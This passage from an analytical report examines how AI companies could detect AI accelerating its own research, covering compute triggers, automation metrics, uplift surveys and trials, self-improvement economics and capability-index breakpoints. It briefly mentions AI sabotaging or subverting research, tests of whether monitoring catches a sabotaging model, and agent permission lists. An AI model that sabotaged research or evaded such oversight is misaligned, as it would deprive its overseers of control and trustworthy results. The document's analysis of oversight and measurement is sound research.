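Heim and Koessler want to use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, and tests to determine what protections those models need. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A false alarm that stops a training run for months does much more harm than one that leads only to a notification and some tests.

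*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Hooker, who called fixed compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. This objection is serious where a small developer might build a dangerous model with little compute. It has less force for takeoff, because the companies most likely to lead one use so much compute that any plausible threshold would cover them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, whereas Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024.

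*Growth* in compute is harder to defend as an alarm. Outsiders can see chip sales and data centres, often well before the models that will use them. But a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so compute could hardly jump in a takeoff that lasted months and came mostly from better software. Compute can also jump without a takeoff. Sales of AI computing power grew roughly 6x in 2023, about twice the pace since 2024 when measured in doublings, because investment surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI was doing little of the research at the time. Growth in training compute could also slow just as AI began to speed up research. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects their length to reach its economic limit around 2027.

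Ho leans towards the view that most software improvements help only in larger training runs. If so, software can't get far ahead of compute, and steady compute growth is a reason to think a takeoff hasn't begun. But he calls the evidence shaky, and the main experiments behind it extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, so I would not base a safety policy on it. Compute records are more useful for explaining an acceleration in capabilities. If compute has grown at its usual pace, a developer can't attribute the acceleration to a new data centre.

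A company might also change who uses its compute without buying more. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If AI agents took over those experiments from human researchers, research could speed up while total compute stayed flat. A trigger based on how much of the experimental compute is directed by AI could fire before any stronger model existed.

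Something like this shift may have begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, before June 2026, AI agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the median researcher's spending on agents rose steeply from late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute had also grown a lot. Agent hours also don't measure how many experiments agents direct. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and anyone writing a trigger would have to decide whether an experiment counts as AI-run if a person chose the question and an agent did everything else.

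OpenAI's records show that compute can move quickly between models. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, and the total barely changed. A trigger based on total compute would have missed this shift. A trigger that restricted AI-run experiments on a single named model would probably just move them to another model.

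## Can AI's share of AI research be measured?

If a person chooses the question for an experiment and an AI agent does everything else, the experiment is almost fully automated when measured in hours of work but not automated at all when measured in decisions. A claim like "AI does 90% of our research" therefore means little unless the speaker says what the 90% is a percentage of.

Suppose a researcher completes one experiment in a 40-hour week: 10 hours choosing the experiment, 12 writing code, 8 reviewing the code and 10 interpreting the results. AI agents then start writing 90% of the code almost instantly, which cuts the writing time to 1.2 hours. Review takes 12 hours instead of 8, because the researcher has to understand code they didn't write. The experiment now takes 33.2 hours, so research goes only 1.2 times as fast. If agents wrote all the code, it would go 1.25 times as fast.

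| What one counts | AI's share in this example |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 90% |
| Kinds of task | Most of one task out of four |
| Hours of human work replaced, before the extra review | 27% |
| Hours saved after the extra review | 17% |
| Decisions about what to test | 0% |
| Spending, if the researcher costs $100 an hour and the agents cost $400 per experiment | 11% |

Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speed-up Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, with human review becoming a bottleneck once staff were producing more code. Ordinary software teams may have the same problem. CircleCI, which runs automated software tests, analysed 28 million test workflows and found that activity had risen 59%. But on the main branch, the shared version of a team's code, activity fell 7% for the median team, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

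### Counting AI-written code

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more. The two figures are compatible because the leaders included scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only code merged for production use. The lower figure also counts code generated by conventional software as not written by Claude, although people didn't write it either.

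The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% is about 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. Some of that 20% is automatically generated or wrongly attributed, so people may not be writing more than before. But the figures don't show that they are writing much less, and most of Claude's code seems to add to what people write rather than replace it.

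The amount of code can grow faster than the amount of research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and its research staff estimate their own gain at about fourfold. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they don't mean that the next model will arrive four years sooner.

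A company can also easily manipulate the share of its code that AI writes. It can raise the figure by letting agents write long-winded code, or lower it by leaving experimental scripts out of the count.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics to use in combination, since no single count is enough. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses and whether people can still oversee the research.

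Five of the metrics are experimental. Three are AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams, and the compute needed to reach a given performance. The other two test whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI instructed to sabotage experiments, and how prone models are to misbehave. Tests of ability are leading indicators, but they usually leave out the vague goals and coordination of real research. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that this is not a real-world training speed-up, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

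For the two survey metrics, staff report how much AI helps them and how it contributes to important decisions, such as launching a training run. A company could add the questions about decisions to its approval forms, where staff would record whether AI supplied the options and whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes. If AI's role in these decisions grew, it would be influencing the direction of research, which a count of code can't show. But researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

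Three metrics are operational, meaning that companies collect them from everyday work. One counts defects in AI-generated work, and another counts attempts by AI to subvert research. The third uses software to record how researchers divide their time, for instance between writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI agents and reviewing their output. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift in time from doing research to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. However, the software can't record someone thinking about a problem on a walk, and the figures may also shift because the company's priorities changed. A more serious problem for a trigger is that a project run entirely by agents takes no researcher time, so it wouldn't appear in the figures. Companies could also understate the time researchers spend working with AI by classifying sessions with coding agents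 as ordinary programming.

The remaining four metrics are organisational. One is capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. A company that spends $800 million on research compute and $200 million on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. But it would also rise, to 86%, if chip prices went up by half and nothing else changed. If AI made good researchers so valuable that their pay doubled, the share would fall to 67% even as automation increased. A company could also lower the figure by recording the cost of its internal agents as a cost of serving customers.

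The distribution of compute is more specific, showing how much a company uses for training, experiments, serving customers and running models for its own staff. If internal use grows faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research, since growth of the business alone would tend to raise both. But internal use could fall because models needed less compute to run, even if they were doing more work, and its share could rise because customers left. Companies also categorize their compute use differently, which makes them hard to compare and gives each some freedom to choose a convenient category.

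Permission lists record what AI agents may do and how much human approval they need, for example to change production code, start a training run or deploy a model. If agents may take more of these steps alone, automation and the need for oversight have probably both increased. A rule based on permissions can be precise, because an agent either may or may not start a large training run without approval. The list can also change before the agents act, whereas most operational and organisational metrics change only afterwards. But written rules may differ from practice. For example, a manager who approves every request within seconds satisfies the rule but provides almost no oversight.

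Headcount, the last organisational metric, is the least suitable for a trigger. A fall in headcount could mean that AI has replaced some researchers, but companies could also keep hiring until automation is complete, because AI may make the remaining human work more valuable.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies, which would collect most of these data themselves, might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside access helps, but the evidence can still be ambiguous. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists model performance, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews among the team's evidence. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure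 how to combine it.

### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial measures how long work takes instead of asking people to guess. From February to June 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to make them faster. The AI tools in that trial are now long out of date, but the gap between expectation and result is still a reason to distrust surveys.

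METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed to these problems. Some participants also found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

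This problem will get worse as AI improves. The people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the hardest to include in a trial that compares work with and without it, so a trigger based on such a trial could rely on too low an estimate of uplift when uplift was rising fastest.

Surveys can estimate AI's contribution without requiring anyone to work without it. In a METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3x as much in March 2025 and 2x as much in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group studied, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between AI's perceived and measured effects. The 1.3x estimate is for a month when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the results don't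 strictly conflict. Still, it would be hard to justify halting a training run based on such estimates.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that needs no group without AI. All participants worked on speeding up the same fine-tuning script, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8x speed-up. Evaluators could repeat this comparison for each new model and multiply the speed-ups to track uplift over time. That would work only if the tasks stayed representative of AI research, and this pilot used one task with an easily measured goal.

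### Can AI choose the experiments?

Anthropic believes people's remaining advantage is in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Researchers call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them.

Jaffe and Sherburn created eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test only describes experiments. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent but had no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted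 each task, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison.

A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

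The multiplier of the leading models, which reflects how quickly they reach good results, doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. In the same runs, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Whether a trigger on the growth of research ability fired would therefore depend on which of these two measures its drafters had picked.

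Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the test shows no difference in originality between people and AI.

The tasks are easier to score than most AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scoring method.

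TasteVal doesn't test the ability to judge which problems are worth studying, and it isn't obvious how to test this. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals, focusing on cases where people agreed. Even for these cases, Anthropic estimated that researchers would agree with the answer key only 77% of the time.

Anthropic also studied 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models may thus be useful for catching researchers' mistakes well before those models can direct research. Success on isolated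 decisions also doesn't show that a model can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### Acceleration or plateau?

Good data on AI's share of research might still not settle whether progress will accelerate. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this question with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

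The participants often had different processes in mind:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and the productivity gain grows from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and then 1,000x.
- **Fizzle:** AI's share also keeps rising, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates coding and experiments but not, for example, the planning of new research programmes, so people continue to limit the pace.
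- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers discover that further progress requires something else that only people can do.

AI's share of the work rises in both the explosion and the fizzle, so the share alone can't distinguish them. It is also a poor measure of how close an explosion might be. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of the original working hours and needs almost no time for them, human labour allows a speed-up of at most 1/(1 − *a*). At 90% the limit is 10x, at 99% it is 100x and at 99.9% it is 1,000x. The share rises by less than ten percentage points while the limit rises a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues give a similar warning: automating the last bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress but barely change the metrics. Human hours per experiment would be a more sensitive measure. For an experiment that used to take 40 hours, they would fall from 4 hours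 to about two and a half minutes. (A shortage of compute would probably slow research long before the 1,000x limit mattered.)

Toner and colleagues found that both groups could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer. When AI automated more research tasks, a sceptic might first respond that these were the easiest to describe and check, and that faster automation only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

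The workshop didn't produce an agreed test, but the indicators it proposed suggest what evidence should change each group's mind. Sceptics should take the possibility of an explosion more seriously if AI moves quickly from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas and setting research strategy, especially on messy tasks with unclear goals. People who expect an explosion should become less confident if researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, or if AI's share of research keeps rising while measured progress doesn't speed up.

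TasteVal came out more than a year after the workshop, and both groups could still cite it. Those who expect acceleration can point to a compute multiplier that doubles every three months. Sceptics can point to final results that show no acceleration and to tasks that a program can score in minutes. A harder test of the sceptics' position would have AI choose its own research problems, then wait to see whether the results improved a leading model. The acceleration this test was meant to predict might begin before the evidence arrived.

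## How much faster does AI progress when researchers get more done?

If AI lets every researcher at a company get twice as much done, the company's models still won't improve twice as fast, for three reasons. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and they would have twice as many ideas to test on the same chips. Some of the improvement in new models comes from bigger training runs, which depend more on buying chips than on how fast researchers work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the same amount of work yields less each year.

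A simple formula covers the first two reasons. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its constants well:

m = (1 − f) + f × s^a

Here m is the progress multiplier, s is how many times faster researchers work with AI, and f is the share of progress that comes from better software (algorithms, data and training methods). The rest, 1 − f, comes from bigger training runs and continues at its usual pace. The exponent a is an elasticity that sets how strongly software progress responds to faster work. If a is 1, doubling s doubles the pace of software progress. If a is 0.5, doubling s makes software progress 1.41 times as fast, and if software also supplies half of all progress, overall progress is only 1.21 times as fast.

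### Anthropic's 4x and Redwood's reply

Anthropic and the AI safety group Redwood Research disagree about how large a is. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. But Anthropic put the progress multiplier below 2, partly because promising ideas still need large experiments, and concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress through productivity gains would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what staff reported.

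Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a true 4x speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up of about 5.3x.

If software supplies half of progress (f = 0.5), Anthropic's estimate requires 40^a = 3, so a is about 0.3. Redwood's requires 4^a = 2.5, so a is about 0.66. Redwood assumes f = 2/3 and a = 0.55, and with that f, Anthropic's estimate implies an a of about 0.25. Under either value of f, Redwood's elasticity is a little over twice Anthropic's. With Anthropic's elasticity, a true 4x increase in researcher output would speed up progress only about 1.3 times.

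Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its figure. Redwood has published its own, but the constants are guesses, and Redwood considers any value of *a* from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. It also says Anthropic may have meant something else by the 40x. If the survey mostly captures a general impression of the model, the survey answer itself might have to reach 40x before progress doubled.

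### What staff mean by 4x

Redwood calls its s "serial labour acceleration". It is how much faster a company's employees would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, to exactly make up for losing AI.

Anthropic asked its staff a different question. According to its later account, it polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026 on how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition was meant to exclude work that people do only because AI has made it easy, but it makes the question hard to answer accurately. Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent for an interactive chart that would have taken a week to build by hand, and the agent finishes in an hour. The researcher may remember this as a 40-fold gain, but without AI they would have drawn a simple graph and lost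 very little.

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers about the *value* of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current AI-assisted tasks would take without AI, which exaggerates the gain. It recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

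Someone supervising four agents may produce as much as four people, but Redwood thinks having four times as many employees is much less useful than having the same employees work four times as fast.

Redwood's own low-confidence guess for the serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5x than 4x. It complained that outsiders couldn't tell what the survey had asked or how long people had spent answering. If Redwood accepted the 4x figure, it would halve its median forecast of the time until AI matches people at AI research, from five years to two and a half. Anthropic has since said that it expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x, because many respondents may not have considered the possible biases.

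Kwa (2026) based its estimate on the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged, which had grown eightfold, rather than on opinions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total uplift under a standard economic model is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. This exceeds the 2x limit that applies when AI speeds up only coding and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. But if that amount were fixed, researchers could never use more than twice as much code, however easy it became to produce. Since they produced eight times as much, Kwa infers that extra code can partly substitute for other work.

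The main weakness of Kwa's estimate is that the new code may be worth less. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range would lower the estimate to about 2x. Staff may also write code because it is fun to do with AI. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5x, well above Redwood's guess, though Kwa's estimate was made three months later.

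The table shows the progress multiplier for each of these estimates, using Redwood's assumption that software supplies two-thirds of progress.

| Elasticity a | If labour speed-up is 1.55x (Redwood) | If 2.5x (Kwa) | If 4x (survey taken literally) | Speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic's statement) | 1.08x | 1.17x | 1.28x | 39x |
| 0.3 (low end of Redwood's range) | 1.09x | 1.21x | 1.34x | 21x |
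| 0.55 (Redwood's best guess) | 1.18x | 1.44x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 (high end of Redwood's range) | 1.24x | 1.60x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

Sources also differ on what counts as progress. Kwa uses Redwood's exponent of 0.55 but finds that a 3.5x speed-up is enough to double progress, because the calculation covers only research and leaves out bigger training runs. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, likewise proposes a danger threshold of 3x for software progress alone. If software supplies half of all progress, Davidson's threshold is equivalent to a doubling of total progress.

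### From a single gain to a feedback loop

The formula gives only the immediate effect and ignores the third reason, that ideas get harder to find. If labour speeds up fourfold and stays there, Redwood's exponent implies that software research at first goes 2.1 times as fast. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, and in the standard economic model of research the pace drifts back to its old rate, assuming staff and compute keep growing as before. Keeping the pace doubled therefore requires an uplift that keeps rising. A one-time speedup still leaves the company ahead of where it would have been, by about eight months if doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency and efficiency normally triples every year.

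Uplift can keep rising because the models keep improving. Whether that is enough depends on two quantities in the economic model:

g = θ × R^λ / A^β

A is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute, and g is the growth rate of A. R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how strongly growth responds to research effort, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

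Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If that doubles research effort, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 and the one after that 6. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, then r is 0.5, and the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months. AI still does all the research in the second case, and may do it much faster than people did, but progress slows with each doubling. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

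### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from past progress. Their first method used the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was large enough to include values below 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. For example, many language models use residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by work on computer vision, so counting only papers on language models misses some of the research behind them.

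The second method used OpenAI's compute spending, which grew about 3.7x a year, and its headcount, which grew about 2.3x. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. On those figures, research effort grew about 3.2x a year while software efficiency grew about 3x, so r is 0.96. The result is very sensitive to the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grew 10x a year, as Ho has guessed elsewhere, r would be about 2.

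Both methods ignore AI researchers' need for compute to run experiments. If the number of researchers rises but the stock of chips stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill count labour as one-third of the total, so they divide r by three. The company-based estimate falls to 0.32, and even Ho's figure of 10x a year gives only 0.67.

### Is compute a bottleneck?

Dividing by three still assumes that more labour always helps at least a little. A stricter view is that extra labour eventually stops speeding up research unless compute grows too. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if labour can easily replace compute, r above 1 is enough for runaway growth. If the two are complements, like left and right shoes, growth runs away only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they find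 fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The elasticity is above 1 if labour and compute can largely replace each other and below 1 if they are complements. From 2014 to 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies shifted their spending towards it. This suggests that they could substitute one for the other, and the estimate is 2.58. But models also grew, so the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than pay. When Whitfill and Wu treated such experiments, rather than compute, as the input researchers need, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

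I wouldn't rely on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Other researchers borrow estimates from the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with unlimited AI researchers and no new chips, software progress could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast as today, depending on the estimate used. An estimate for US manufacturing that Epoch AI had cited gives a maximum of about 6 times.

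Forethought thinks most of these ceilings are too low. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The data also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments isn't fixed.

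Sceptics can reply that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest models, and that these experiments grow as the models do. Forethought answers that the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms haven't improved more slowly. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, though the large growth in total compute and staff over the same decade may have hidden a weaker one.

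Forethought's preferred range puts the ceiling at 32x or higher. Within that range, compute would hardly slow progress until AI had multiplied research labour about 100,000-fold. But this assumes labour and compute contribute equally today. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the same formula lowers the 32x ceiling to about 8x and the 6x ceiling to less than 3x. Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

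Even plentiful compute might not be enough, because some work has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they don't duplicate each other's work. Better coordination tools can raise the number of agents who work usefully at once, but those tools also have to be invented. If they improve quickly enough, r above 1 still leads to runaway growth. If they improve somewhat more slowly, runaway growth takes longer. If they improve only enough to sustain steady growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed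 time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### What a policy can infer from an uplift figure

A low uplift figure is more informative than a high one. For any elasticity in Redwood's range, total progress doesn't double until labour has sped up by a factor of at least 3.7. Survey estimates tend to be too high, so if a carefully worded survey gave 1.5x, a company could be fairly confident that its researchers' use of AI had not doubled the pace of progress. A survey result of 4x could mean almost anything from a slight acceleration to a doubling, which is a reason to measure progress directly.

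Whether acceleration will sustain itself depends on how much uplift *increases* as models improve, which the level of uplift doesn't show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, puts the threshold at about 15% more research productivity for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index. Moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, for example, would have to make researchers about 15% more productive. Even the 4x uplift from Anthropic's survey, which is very likely an overestimate according to the paper, implies only 9% per point. But in a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of the economists call this calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A company that wanted to use this threshold would have to ask the same uplift question about every new model, since a single survey gives no rate of increase.

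Fast progress does not prove that there is a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number, similar to the one for epidemics. If the number is above 1, the effect of each small improvement grows from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. It can also stay below 1 while progress is rapid for other reasons, such as a surge in investment.

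Davidson gives uplift a smaller role. His warning sign is as much software progress in 18 months as three years would bring at the 2020–23 pace. A company that observed this would pause at least temporarily and use surveys and randomised trials to help decide whether AI was the cause.

However, a trigger that counts only the acceleration caused by AI can fire late. Kwa illustrates this with Anthropic's threshold, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. If labour speeds up 3.5 times while compute grows eightfold over two years, AI's contribution to research just reaches 2x under Redwood's exponent. Research as a whole would by then be about five times as fast, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

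## Can a jump or bend in test scores be detected in time?

To measure progress directly, a company has to compare its newest models with those from several years ago, but few tests stay useful for that long. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both answer almost every question correctly on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. A capability index avoids this problem by placing models that took different tests on one scale.

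### How a capability index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

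Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark of difficulty 0 and scored 73%, while model B has taken only a hard one and scored 50%. These scores alone are not enough to compare A and B. But a third model took both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model's score on the easy one gives it a capability of 2, and its 50% on the hard one means that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. B scored 50% on the hard benchmark too, so its capability is 2, while A's 73% on the easy one gives it a capability of 1.

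Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method but a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

The equation simplifies capability to a single quantity. For example, some Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The benchmarks' weights are also partly accidental, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information.

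### Two lines and a ratio

Ho and colleagues look for acceleration by plotting the best models' scores against time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. Changing the index's units or zero point doesn't affect the ratio.

In the real data, the best-fitting breakpoint was in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for detection.

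They also tried the method on simulated data. When the pace of every model doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. But the method also found an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. If real accelerations occurred in one of every ten periods that a regulator examined, and the method caught them all, it would raise about 44 alarms in 100 periods, 34 of them false. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Such an alarm would hardly justify halting training.

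### Anthropic's three breakpoints

Anthropic applied the method to its own models in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The table shows both ends of that range.

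| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio | Above 2x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | Yes |

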